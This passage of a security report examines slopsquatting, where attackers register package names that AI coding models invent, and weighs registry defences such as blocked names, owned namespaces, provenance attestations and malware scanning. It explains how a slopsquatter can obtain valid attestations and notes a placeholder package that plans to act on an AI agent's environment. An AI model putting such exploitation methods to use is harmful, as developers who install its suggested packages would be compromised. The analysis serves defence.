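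Another objection in the thread was that the volunteers would have to decide which legitimate projects could have a name, and an attacker could trick them into handing one over. Users also have to trust the volunteers' code. The description of one SquatGuard package includes a notice that an AI hallucination may have led visitors there, and a plan for such packages to deal with suspicious content and clean up an AI agent's environment. An administrator's block avoids both risks because it gives nobody control of the name and runs no code.

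One advantage of private placeholders is that they can send people to the right package. *Typosquatting in package managers* describes a RubyGems package called `bundle`, which Will Leinweber registered in 2011. People install it by mistake when they want `bundler`, and it only installs `bundler`. It has had 8 million downloads. This works because Leinweber is trustworthy, and it would be safer if the registry owned the package. A registry could offer the same help without a package by suggesting the right name in the error message, though for many invented names no single package is clearly the right one.

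### Names that once hosted malware

When PyPI's administrators remove malware, they often prohibit its name as well, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). Some names may therefore remain available, and outsiders can't easily tell which. For example, Churilov's models suggested ten names that had belonged to malware. Those packages are gone, but a missing package looks the same whether PyPI has prohibited its name or would let someone else register it.

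On npm, a security placeholder publicly marks a name as taken, but two names with malware records in Churilov's data have no placeholder. Al-Zofi reports that npm does not let anyone reuse such a name immediately, which implies that it may become available later.

If PyPI has prohibited a name that a model recommends, `pip install` fails and the user learns at once that something is wrong. If npm holds the name, the install succeeds but delivers an empty package. The user may not notice until the program fails to run, and a tool that only checks whether packages exist will accept the name. npm can count downloads of its placeholder to track continuing requests for the name, and PyPI could get similar information from its log of failed requests.

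PyPI's larger gap is that its current rules let any other user register a project's name once the owner deletes the project. DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers* reports that the software company JFrog found the name becomes available immediately. Automated build systems that still request the old project may then install whatever a stranger has published under that name. ReversingLabs' *Package names repurposed to push malware on PyPI* reports a case in which attackers reused the name of a removed package. A name used for malware can also become available again if the malware's publisher deletes the project before the administrators act.

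CRAN, the R language's registry, has a policy of refusing any name that conflicts with a current or past package. CRAN can pass an abandoned package to somebody else if its maintainer is unreachable, but a newcomer cannot use the old name for an unrelated package.

PyPI could adopt the same rule without blocking many names. Spracklen and colleagues found that the number of packages that had disappeared from PyPI equals only 1.5 percent of the number it holds today. A permanent ban on reuse might annoy an owner who deletes a project and later wants the name back, so PyPI could make an exception for the original account unless the project had contained malware.

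## Do owned namespaces protect against invented names?

A namespace is a prefix under which only its owner can publish packages. If a model invents a package name under a prefix that a real project owns, no outsider can register it, and attempts to install it will keep failing. This protects against names that nobody predicted, whereas a prohibited-name list blocks only the names someone has added to it. However, most invented names have no such prefix.

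### How a publisher comes to own a prefix

Registries have different requirements for claiming a prefix. The table is based mainly on Nesbitt's *package management namespaces* (2026), a comparison of naming systems.

| Where | Form of the name | How a publisher gets the prefix | Does every package need one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `@owner/name` | Signs up under that name before anyone else | No |
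| Packagist (PHP) | `vendor/name` | Claims the vendor name before anyone else | Yes |
| Maven Central (Java) | `com.example:name` | Proves control of the domain or of a GitHub account | Yes |
| Go | `github.com/owner/name` | Controls the address that holds the code | Yes |
| NuGet (.NET) | `Owner.Name` | Applies by email to the registry's staff | No |

npm calls its prefixes scopes and introduced them in 2014. Lev and Potiuk (2024), in *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved prefixes on PyPI, explain that everyone who signs up with npm receives the scope that matches their name. Packagist also gives vendor names to whoever comes first, but it has always required one. Nesbitt points out that this moves squatting up a level, because a stranger who claimed a company's name as a vendor would control every package name under it.

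To publish under `com.example` on Maven Central, publishers have to prove that they control `example.com` by adding a DNS record to the domain. People without a domain can use `io.github.` followed by their GitHub username.

A Go package's name is the address of its code and isn't assigned by a registry, so only the GitHub account `gorilla` can publish `github.com/gorilla/mux`. Go's tools fetch the code from that address or from a proxy server that keeps copies.

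NuGet originally allowed any name and added reserved prefixes in October 2017. Once Microsoft had reserved `Microsoft.`, NuGet refused new packages under that prefix from anyone else but left existing ones in place. The owner's packages carry a checkmark. An owner can give another account part of a prefix, or make the prefix public so that anyone can publish under it, though their packages don't get the checkmark.

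### Invented names under a real owner's prefix

The four `@ember` names account for 71 percent of the mentions of npm names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Most mentions of these shared names were therefore harmless, because an attacker could not register a name in that scope.

The same thing happens with less common projects. When a user asked for a diagram of a database, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and gave an address for its npm page. No such package exists, but someone already publishes other packages under `@dbml`, so only the owner of that scope could create it. Churilov's rates still count it as an invented name, so they overstate how many invented npm names an attacker could use. The paper gives no count of owned scopes among the other 520 invented npm names, so the size of the overstatement is unclear.

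Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* tested four models in early 2024 with 47,803 how-to questions about Python, Node.js, Ruby, Go and .NET. All four models invented many Go and .NET packages, but an attacker could not have registered most of them. The invented Go addresses often fell under an existing GitHub account or domain, and the invented .NET names often began with reserved prefixes such as those of Microsoft and Google.

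*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a summary of the study published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-4 named an invented package in answer to 30.9 percent of the Go questions and 28.7 percent of the .NET questions, compared with 25 percent for Python, 23.5 percent for Ruby and 19.3 percent for Node.js. But among the questions that produced an invented name, an attacker could have exploited only 2.9 percent for Go and 21.2 percent for .NET. If those shares held for GPT-4, fewer than 1 percent of its Go answers and about 6 percent of its .NET answers would have given an attacker a usable name.

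Owned namespaces made invented names less useful to attackers, but they did not make the models more accurate, since the two ecosystems with the most owned names had the highest rates of invention. The gap between Go and .NET also fits their rules, because every Go package has an owner in its name and only some .NET packages do. The study is a weak guide to the present because its models are several generations old, and the languages also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

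### PyPI's reserved prefixes

PyPI has no namespaces yet, but PEP 752 was accepted at the end of June 2026, according to Nesbitt's *package name prefixes* (2026). It lets an organisation apply for a prefix such as `google-cloud-`. PyPI would then reject any new project whose name begins with it, unless the project comes from the owner or an organisation the owner shares the prefix with. A grant for `foo` covers `foo-bar` but not `foobar`. pip and other package managers need no changes because the format of package names stays the same.

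If Hugging Face had owned the prefix `huggingface-` in 2024, PyPI would have refused Lanyado's `huggingface-cli`, the best-known slopsquatting test. A similar rule on npm would not have stopped `react-codeshift`, because 86,142 npm packages begin with `react-` and no single organisation could reasonably claim that prefix.

The proposal gives four example prefixes, `google-cloud-`, `opentelemetry-`, `apache-airflow-providers-` and `types-`. Nesbitt counted 1,984 packages under them, about 0.2 percent of PyPI. Their share of invented names could be much larger, because models extend naming patterns and these prefixes have very regular ones. Packages that begin with `types-`, for example, add type information to an existing library and end with that library's name, so a model can easily invent a name for one that doesn't exist. Churilov or PyPI could measure the benefit by counting how many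 of the 1,746 invented PyPI names begin with a prefix that one organisation dominates.

PyPI could also reserve prefixes without waiting for anyone to apply. The January 2026 text of PEP 752 allows a registry to create hidden grants, which keep others from claiming a prefix and do not appear in public. If models kept inventing names under a prefix that nobody legitimately used, PyPI could block them all with one hidden grant, whereas its prohibited-name list would need an entry for each name.

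*PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), which was still a draft in September 2026, proposes rules for who may apply for a prefix on PyPI. The prefix should be longer than three characters, clearly identify its owner and not be a common word like "tool". The organisation should already be using it, and there should be evidence that leaving it open would cause confusion or harm. PyPI would review paying organisations' applications first and be more lenient about prefixes they do not use yet. Other applicants would have to be large open-source projects, universities, government bodies or non-profits. `types-`, one of the four examples, may break Lev's own rule against common words, since "types" is an ordinary word in programming.

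Lev favours paying organisations because PyPI is short of staff and needs the income to pay reviewers. In the forum thread *PEP 752*, one Python programmer objects to putting corporations in a tier above volunteers and would prefer namespaces for every user. A participant in the thread *PEP 755* would rather do nothing, because they think the policy adds work for PyPI without a clear benefit. Neither of them mentions protection against invented names, which adds to the benefit of namespaces without adding to the work of reviewing an application.

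### Rust's version

crates.io, the Rust registry, is taking a different route, known as RFC 3243. Under Rust's *packages_as_namespaces* (2022), whoever owns a package called `foo` may publish `foo::bar`, and nobody else may. Owners do not have to apply, and the registry's staff have nothing to review. No existing package has `::` in its name, so the new names cannot clash with old ones.

The plan is meant to let a project divide its code among several packages. For example, `clap_derive`, part of a library for command-line programs, could become `clap::derive`. Ed Page (epage), who works on Rust's package manager, Cargo, writes that many people mistake the plan for a system of organisation namespaces.

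The plan protects against slopsquatting less than PEP 752 does, because it leaves names with hyphens and underscores open to everyone. Models learned Rust from code that uses such names, so they will probably keep inventing similar ones. Many authors publish the 702 packages whose names begin with `serde-`, so an outsider could add another without attracting notice.

Under the rule, namespaces also go to whoever took the short name years ago. Nesbitt examined the 166 prefixes that at least 100 packages on crates.io share. For 156 of them, a package with exactly that name exists, but 37 percent of those packages had no release in the past five years and 20 percent have had only one version. Individuals with no connection to Google or Amazon own `google` and `aws`. If a model invented a package under `google::`, only the individual who owns `google` could register it.

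Nobody can use the system yet. Rust's 2026 project goal describes the work on Cargo and the compiler as partly complete, says crates.io has only an outdated prototype, and lists nobody as responsible for the remaining tasks. In February, b-naber (2026) submitted the compiler changes in *Introduce changes for packages as namespaces*. The reviewer asked for them to be split in two and admitted to a "strong personal hate towards this feature". Developers were still working on the feature in July.

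### Prefixes that many people share

On every registry that Nesbitt examined, the biggest prefixes are mostly conventions that belong to nobody. Programmers who write an add-on for the web framework Django start its name with `django-`, as Django's documentation encourages. PyPI has 17,450 such packages from thousands of authors and gains about a thousand more each year. This convention and five similar ones cover about 25,000 packages, more than twelve times as many as PEP 752's four examples.

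If the Django Software Foundation reserved `django-`, maintainers of existing packages could still publish updates, but PyPI would reject the thousand new packages. An earlier draft of PEP 752 let owners mark a prefix as open to everyone. The final version dropped this option, which would not have helped against slopsquatting because attackers could have used the open prefix too.

NuGet's public reservations let outsiders publish under a reserved prefix. Nesbitt found that only 6 percent of the 776 packages under `Serilog.`, the prefix of a logging library, carry the checkmark, and that outsiders were still publishing new ones in 2025. An attacker could therefore probably register an invented `Serilog.` name. The only sign would be a missing checkmark, and most genuine add-ons lack one too.

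npm's scopes leave a similar gap, because the older names without a scope remain in use. The Babel project has 239 packages under `@babel/`, while 6,099 packages begin with `babel-`. A model that writes a hyphen where it should have written a scope takes the user from a prefix that Babel controls to one that anybody can use.

Reserving a prefix does not remove packages already registered under it, including any invented names an attacker registered first. Lev and Potiuk expect PyPI to remove the malicious ones under its existing rules for disputed projects. Lev also proposes a warning on the project page of any package under the prefix that does not belong to the prefix's owner, but a person who runs `pip install` does not see that page. PyPI's data for each project would include the same information, so a package manager or coding agent could check it before installing.

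### When the model gets the owner wrong

A prefix protects users only if somebody trustworthy owns it. In one test, Dasu and colleagues asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, using a made-up scoped name. MiniMax-M3, the model that did best in their study, replied that the package came from a scope belonging to Microsoft, gave an install command and described the package's options.

The model invented the owner but not this name, so the reader has no reason to check, as Dasu and colleagues note. If nobody has taken the scope, an attacker can get it by signing up with npm under the scope's name. The attacker would then control every package name in it, including any others that models invented there.

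Packagist users face the same problem with real packages, because they have to know the vendor. Nesbitt gives the example of `guzzlehttp/guzzle`, which could just as plausibly have been named `guzzle/guzzle`. A model can get either part of a two-part name wrong. The Go results suggest that models usually choose an owner who exists, but nobody has repeated that test with current models.

### When ownership lapses

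Maven Central checks a domain when a publisher first claims the prefix, but the domain can later expire. In January 2024 the security company Oversecured examined 33,938 domains behind Maven prefixes and found that 6,170 of them, or 18 percent, had expired or were for sale. Someone who bought one of these domains could have tried to claim its prefix and, if that worked, published new versions of existing packages or registered any name that models invent under the prefix. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, disabled accounts tied to expired domains and tightened its checks but has not announced continuous monitoring.

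Go has the same weakness with abandoned GitHub accounts. An attacker can register the old username and recreate a package at its old address. Go's proxy limits the damage because it keeps copies of the versions people have already used. An invented package has no earlier copy, so the proxy offers no protection.

In the Rust discussion thread *[Pre-RFC] DNS domains as package namespaces*, one participant worries that an expired domain could let an attacker run code on programmers' machines. Another replies that crates.io could record who owned the domain when the namespace began, and prevent a later buyer from updating the namespace's packages or adding new ones. The block on new packages is the relevant protection against invented names, because an attacker would have to add a package to exploit one.

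In another thread on *PEP 752*, a participant asks what happens to a PyPI prefix if the company that reserved it collapses. The safest outcome against slopsquatting is for the prefix to stay reserved and unusable. But under Lev's draft, deleting an organisation frees any prefix it has not shared, and every invented name under it becomes available again at once.

### Do registries with namespaces see fewer attacks?

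No published study appears to have compared the number of squatting attacks on registries with and without namespaces, adjusting for registry size. Neupane and colleagues covered only npm, PyPI and RubyGems, where most or all packages have names with no owner's namespace.

A simple count of attacks would also be misleading, because attackers favor registries with more potential victims. NuGet is closest to PyPI in size, with 828,361 packages to PyPI's 912,665, but the number of packages is a poor guide to how many people install an unfamiliar one on a model's advice. A low number of attacks on Maven Central or Packagist could reflect their rules, their smaller appeal to attackers or less searching by researchers.

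Comparisons within one registry avoid this problem, since the users and attackers are the same. On npm, 37 percent of the 4.26 million packages have a scope. A study could compare how often attackers imitate scoped and unscoped packages of similar popularity. Another study could use Clojars, a registry for the language Clojure, which once let people publish under any prefix but in 2021 began to require proof of ownership for new projects. Counting malicious packages before and after the change would help isolate the rule's effect, although Clojars may be too small to have had many.

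The available evidence suggests that scopes prevent some attacks but move others elsewhere. One of Neupane's largest groups of attacks drops the owner's prefix or merges it into the package name, which works only because the real package has a prefix. PhantomRaven's attacker also published under scopes that resembled the names of real companies. Scopes do not deter bulk uploads either. Nesbitt found a series of npm scopes with random-looking names from a spam wave in April 2024, each holding 1,500 to 1,900 packages.

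Sonatype has argued for verified namespaces since 2021, when it published *Why Namespacing Matters in Public Open Source Repositories*. It criticizes npm for not checking who may claim a scope, which let Alex Birsan publish packages under scopes that companies used internally but had never registered. Sonatype is not a neutral source, but it is right that npm protects a scope only after somebody has claimed it. *Child Thread*, a survey for Rust developers, reaches much the same conclusion about npm, Maven Central and NuGet, finding that namespaces limit squatting to the prefix itself.

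### Should every new package need a namespace?

If a registry required an owner's prefix in every new package name, it would block all invented names without one, including those that nobody has discovered. Existing packages would keep their names, so old projects would install as before. PyPI would have refused all 22 of the invented names that people registered there in the six months after Churilov's test. Any honest publishers among the people who registered them could have used the same word after their own prefix, whereas they can't use a prohibited name at all.

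A registry can start requiring owned namespaces after it already has many projects by exempting the older ones, as Clojars did. But Clojars names already had a place for the prefix, and the tools could already read it.

npm is in a similar position, because its users have had scopes for twelve years. Nesbitt argues that npm can never require them "without breaking the world", since so much software depends on names like `express`. That is a strong argument against renaming existing packages, but it does not apply to a rule for new ones. The rule would still be awkward for some authors. ESLint and Babel, for example, find add-ons by looking for names that begin with `eslint-plugin-` or `babel-plugin-`.

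The change would be much harder on PyPI. Lev and Potiuk rejected npm's form of name, `@foo/bar`. Package managers, security scanners and editors would all need updates, and older tools could not install the new packages. Python also has a single set of import names, so a project could not easily use two packages with the same name from different owners. People would also confuse `@foo/bar` with `foo-bar`, as npm's users already do.

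PyPI could avoid the new form by giving every user a prefix that ends in a hyphen, but Lev and Potiuk reject this too. Users would compete for a limited supply of prefixes, and no registry has enough staff to vet them all. Requiring a domain instead would shut out many hobbyists, and epage lists fairness to people without domains as a requirement for any Rust design.

A compulsory prefix would also change what models invent over time. As more new packages carried an owner's name, models would write more names of that form and probably invent more owners. Where scopes are free, as on npm, attackers would then have reason to register the invented owners' names. Requiring proof of domain ownership would make each attempt more expensive.

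npm could therefore adopt the rule with less disruption, but PyPI would gain more from it, because about three quarters of the distinct invented names in Churilov's data are Python ones.

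## What does a provenance attestation prove about a new package?

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source repository and build workflow produced a package file. It proves where the file came from, but an attacker who registers a hallucinated package name can build malware in their own repository and attest to it truthfully. Attestations are more useful for packages with a history, because a registry can warn users when a package's files start coming from a different repository or workflow. Most of the publishing rules that npm and PyPI have introduced since 2025 also protect existing packages rather than users who install a new one on a model's advice.

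### How trusted publishing works

Most attestations come from trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. Before that, maintainers who automated their releases stored a long-lived publishing token on the build server, where a thief could copy it. With trusted publishing, the build workflow proves its identity each time it runs:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
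2. When the workflow runs, GitHub (or a similar service) issues it an identity token, a signed record of the repository and workflow.
3. The workflow sends the token to the registry. The blockchain project Optimism, which moved its own packages to this system, explains that npm checks who issued the token, which workflow it identifies and which service it is for.
4. If the details match the maintainer's settings, the registry issues a publishing token for that one package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, writes that it expires within minutes, while npm's technical documentation gives a typical lifetime of one hour.
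5. The workflow uploads the package and discards the token.

### From identity token to public statement

PyPI can now use the identity token to tell which workflow uploaded the file, but it can't show users the token because it is a secret credential. Trail of Bits, a security company, encountered this problem while helping to build PyPI's system and discusses it in *Attestations* (2024). PyPI could publish the details from the token instead, but users would have to trust PyPI to report them accurately. The workflow therefore uses the token to obtain a signature that anyone can check.

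The workflow creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and an identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a certificate linking the key to the workflow. The certificate expires within minutes. The workflow then signs a statement that contains the package file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Sigstore's public log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records the signature and shows that the certificate was valid when the workflow signed. The workflow can then delete the private key so nobody can steal it later.

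The statement's contents depend on the registry and the attestation type. The table is based on Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) and PyPI (2026).

| Attestation | What it records | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| npm provenance | Source repository, commit (the exact version of the source code) and build workflow | The workflow, through Sigstore |
| npm publish attestation | That npm released this file as this version | npm, with its own key |
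| PyPI Publish attestation | Which trusted publisher uploaded the file | The workflow, through Sigstore |
| SLSA Build Provenance on PyPI | Source commit, build platform and build instructions | The workflow, through Sigstore |

PyPI's attestation system follows a standard called PEP 740. By default, PyPI's publishing tool for GitHub produces only the PyPI Publish attestation. Even the current release of pip has only that attestation.

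SLSA is a set of standards for build security, and its build levels rank provenance records by how hard they are to forge. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, so that maintainers cannot write their own. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing keys. None of the levels covers the code itself, so malware built on a well-protected service can meet all three.

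### What a verifier can check

A verification program calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the statement. It also checks the signature against the certificate and confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and logged the signature before the certificate expired. If every check passes, the workflow named in the certificate signed exactly this file.

The program must then decide whether this is the *right* workflow. For an update to a known package, it can check where earlier releases came from. For a first release, it can only compare against the repository the publisher named. If a model invented the package name, the user had no particular publisher in mind either.

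Debian's signatures prove more, because Debian vets its uploaders, builds their packages on its own machines and then signs them, as Nesbitt explains. npm and PyPI accept uploads from anyone with an account. npm also signs packages with its own key, which shows that a file hasn't changed since its upload. This helps detect tampering by a mirror, but npm signs malware in the same way as any other package.

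### Why a slopsquatter can pass

A slopsquatter can get an attestation for a malicious package by creating a GitHub repository for `<invented-name>`, adding the code and a standard publishing workflow, and releasing the package from there. The attestation will correctly identify the slopsquatter's repository. A company firewall that admits only attested packages would let the package through.

Getting an attestation takes a slopsquatter little extra work. On PyPI, the slopsquatter can set up trusted publishing before the project exists, so even the first release can have an attestation. npm requires the package to exist before trusted publishing can be set up, but its older `--provenance` option, from 2023, works without trusted publishing. The slopsquatter could also upload a harmless first version by hand and attest the second.

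An attestation could even make an attacker's package look more trustworthy. Raj and Sahu's classifier, for example, relied heavily on whether a package links to a GitHub page. A package published from GitHub has such a link, so a similar tool might rate it above an honest beginner's package uploaded from a laptop.

Attestation has some disadvantages for a slopsquatter. npm generates provenance only for public repositories, so researchers can read the source code, although many malicious packages contain only a short program that downloads the rest. Attestation also links packages built from the same repository. The attacker behind npm's August 2026 wave spread hundreds of packages across many accounts, and if they had all come from one attested repository, npm could have found them with a single search. But attestation is optional, so an attacker can avoid these disadvantages by leaving it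 out.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Attackers have already published malware with valid attestations, in the following cases by taking over the publishing process of legitimate packages.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked publishing token, and those files had no attestations. The difference helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each release.

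On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages under `@redhat-cloud-services`, one of Red Hat's npm scopes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, counts 32 packages. In BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, Proulx (2026) explains that the attackers used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow to temporary branches (side copies of the project's code). npm checked only the workflow's filename, so it accepted the fake workflow from any branch. The provenance correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody looked at that record.

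The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September 2026, when the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package with valid provenance (Mascellino, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, 2026).

In each of these cases, the attackers had to get into someone else's project before npm or PyPI would accept their files as coming from it. A slopsquatter can skip that step because they own the project.

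### The npm flaw of October 2026

A flaw in npm's trusted publishing allowed attackers to publish new versions of other people's packages without stealing anything. The security company Bloom Security found it and reported it to GitHub on June 6, 2026. GitHub announced a fix on October 2.

When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's address (`owner/repository`). GitHub gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token. npm ignored these numbers until the first successful release from that repository. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, its old address could become available. An attacker could create a repository at that address, add a workflow with the expected filename, and publish.

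Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Zorz reports that GitHub permanently retires the addresses of some popular repositories, but Bloom had already excluded those from its count. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw maliciously.

The release Bloom published had a valid provenance attestation for the repository that had taken over the old address. A verifier that compared only addresses would have found that it matched the package's settings. Tools that compare the sources of two packages should therefore use GitHub's permanent numbers, since an address can pass to a new owner, just as an expired domain behind a Maven prefix can.

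npm now cancels a trusted publishing setup if the maintainer does not complete a release with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm also stopped accepting tokens from workflows that a comment on GitHub has triggered. GitHub did not make clear whether npm also applied the permanent link to setups that had published before the change.

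The npm Trusted Publishing flaw affected only existing packages, so it did not help anyone exploit invented names. Bloom's research is relevant to slopsquatting mainly for its data on how often coding agents install software. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. These figures come from companies that Bloom monitors, so they may not be typical. At 350 packages a month, few developers would check the provenance of each one by hand.

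### What PyPI's security tab shows

Since November 2026, each project page on PyPI has had a security tab that shows whether the files in a release have attestations. PyPI puts every release into one of two basic states and adds a warning when something looks unusual. *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes all four warnings. The last column of the table covers a package that a slopsquatter has just created.

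| State or warning | When PyPI shows it | Could it appear on a first release? |
|---|---|---|
| Full provenance | Every file has an attestation | Yes, if the slopsquatter uses trusted publishing |
| No provenance | No file has an attestation | Yes |
| Warning: incomplete provenance | Only some files have attestations | Only if the slopsquatter is careless |
| Warning: inconsistent provenance | Files in one release come from different repositories or build systems | Only if the slopsquatter is careless |
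| Warning: change of provenance | The repository or workflow differs from that of an earlier version | No |
| Warning: loss of provenance | The project used to provide attestations and has stopped | No |

The warnings about changed or lost provenance are the most useful for detecting account takeover. For example, the files uploaded with the stolen token after the Ultralytics attack would have triggered one. But both warnings depend on earlier releases, so a new package can't trigger them.

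The page design may also favour a careful slopsquatter over an honest beginner. If every file in a release has an attestation, PyPI shows this in the sidebar of the project's main page. It shows no notice for a release without attestations. PyPI stresses that a lack of attestations doesn't make a release malicious, and advises users to look at the maintainer's history, the pattern of releases and activity in the repository, but a new package has little of any of these.

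The design follows researchers' interviews with maintainers, security specialists and ordinary users. *Clearer Security Signals* (2026), published by OpenSSF, which funded the work, reports that less experienced users often lacked the background to interpret attestations, and that most people cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. Clear labels help users who lack that background, but people may read "full provenance" as approval. The labels also don't reach people or agents who run `pip install`, since they never see the page.

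### Comparing a new name with the project it resembles

An attestation can help when an invented name seems to belong to a real project. For example, `huggingface-cli` sounds like an official Hugging Face package. If the real `huggingface-hub` had attestations from the company's GitHub account, a package manager or coding agent could check whether `huggingface-cli` came from the same account and, if it didn't, warn the user before installing it.

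A provenance attestation is useful because other links between a package and a repository are easy to fake. Without one, a publisher can list the genuine project's repository as the package's source. npm generates provenance only if the listed repository matches the one the package was built from. An imitator must therefore either copy the real project's link and go without provenance, or get provenance that names a different repository.

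Comparing a new package's source repository with that of a similarly named project would produce many false alarms for shared prefixes such as `django-`, because each author publishes from their own repository. The comparison also requires a genuine project, and the registered package with the closest spelling may not be the one the model should have named. If the name resembles no existing package, the attestation only identifies the slopsquatter's repository, whose age and past activity may be more informative than the package itself.

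A registry is well placed to make the comparison because it holds the attestations for both packages. PyPI could, for example, note on the security tab when a new project's name begins with a well-known project's name but the project comes from a different GitHub account. Putting the same information in the data that package managers read would be better, because they could act on it before installation.

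### Does a missing attestation mean anything?

Whether a missing attestation is suspicious depends on how many honest packages have one. When PyPI launched attestations in November 2024, Trail of Bits estimated that roughly 20,000 packages could produce them by default, as Willison notes in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI had already held 448,941 projects 18 months earlier, so these were less than 5 percent of the total. The tracker "Are We PEP 740 Yet?" gave a similar share, 5 percent, for PyPI's 360 most-downloaded packages, although attestations had been the default for only about two weeks.

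Adoption has probably grown since then, but many honest packages still have no attestations. PyPI describes "no provenance" as typical of older releases and of projects that have not set up trusted publishing. Some maintainers who use trusted publishing still get no attestation. As of 2024, PyPI projects got them automatically only if they published from GitHub with one particular tool (PyPI, 2024). npm doesn't generate provenance for private repositories, or for packages published through CircleCI, another build service. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub discussions about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles were complicated setup and unclear communication.

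A missing attestation is stronger evidence that a package is malicious when more honest packages have attestations. Suppose 5 percent of honest new packages had attestations and no malicious ones did. A missing attestation would then multiply the odds that a package was malicious by only 1.05 (1 divided by 0.95). If 90 percent of honest packages had them, the factor would be 10. But slopsquatters would also have more reason to add attestations by then, and each one who did would weaken this evidence.

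The calculation requires the share of *new* packages that have attestations, which could differ from the share of popular ones. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI gained 130,000 projects in 2025. PyPI could count how many of these attested their first release, and how many of those it later removed as malware had attested theirs. The two counts would show whether a package manager should treat an unattested first release with more caution.

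### Reforms against account takeover

npm made its largest recent changes to publishing in response to Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals maintainers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the first wave, in September 2025, compromised 195 packages and more than 500 versions. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* describes a second wave that spread more aggressively through stolen credentials.

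The table lists the main reforms and their effect on a slopsquatter, who publishes from their own account.

| Reform | Date | Effect on a slopsquatter |
|---|---|---|
| npm publishing tokens expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | October 2025 | Has to renew the token |
| npm revokes its older, long-lived tokens | December 2025 | Has to use the newer kind |
| npm offers staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release with a second login step | May 2026 | Approves their own release |
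| npm makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code | June 2026 | None |
| PyPI refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old | July 2026 | None |
| npm stops tokens that skip two-factor login from publishing directly | Planned for January 2027 | May slow down bulk uploads |

PyPI's 14-day rule defends against takeover with little disruption to legitimate projects. It stops an intruder from adding a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that developers had worried about projects that add files for new Python versions later. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had published a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release.

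The token reforms were harder on maintainers, who suddenly had to log in every two hours until npm extended the limit to twelve (Gooding, 2026, *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*). The JavaScript developer Nicholas Zakas argued that GitHub had focused too much on credentials and should instead look for unusual releases, such as those from an unexpected location. This would catch more takeovers, but like PyPI's warnings, it compares a release with the package's history, which a new package lacks.

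The change planned for January 2027 is the most likely to affect new names. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains that automated workflows will still be able to put packages in the staging queue, but a person will have to approve their release. An attacker who wanted to publish hundreds of packages in two days would need to have them all approved, but npm is also introducing batch approval, which covers up to 100 packages with a single login check. Eight approvals would cover the 788 packages that OpenSourceMalware tracked in August 2026, if they all came from one account.

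### First releases on npm

Staged publishing only recently began to work for a package's first release on npm. Trusted publishing still doesn't, because maintainers configure it in the settings of an existing package. Configuring it from the command line also requires the package to exist, according to npm's instructions.

npm now allows staged publishing for new packages, according to its current documentation. In August 2026, InfoQ (2026) still reported that a package had to exist before anyone could stage a version of it. When somebody stages a new package, npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder, version `0.0.0-stage`, and keeps the real contents private until a maintainer approves them. The maintainer should then be able to set up trusted publishing for the placeholder, so that the first real version comes from an attested workflow.

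This helps honest maintainers who want to avoid long-lived tokens, but it also gives anyone another way to claim a name before releasing code. The version number makes these placeholders easy to recognise, so a coding tool could treat a package at `0.0.0-stage` as nonexistent.

Staging gives npm time to inspect a new package before anyone else can install it. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can approve a staged release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. How well this protects against a slopsquatter depends on the scanner.

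## Can scanning stop a malicious package before it is installed?

Publish-time scanning automatically inspects an uploaded package before anyone can install it. It checks the package's code, so a slopsquatter cannot pass just by having a valid account, an unclaimed name and genuine provenance. npm announced such a scan in July 2026. PyPI has none, and instead removes malware after release, when outside researchers and users report it. Scanners catch crude and familiar malware fairly well, but neither registry has published how much malware scanners miss.

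### What npm does with an upload

According to GitHub, npm scans a package and then releases it, holds it until a person has reviewed it, or blocks it. The delay is usually five minutes but can reach 15 minutes or more for large packages or during busy periods. Until the scan finishes, the publisher can neither withdraw the new version nor mark it as outdated.

If npm blocks a package, the publisher "may receive a notification with the option to appeal". GitHub gives no deadline for answering appeals. npm may also act against the publisher's account, depending on how serious the finding is and how confident npm is in it.

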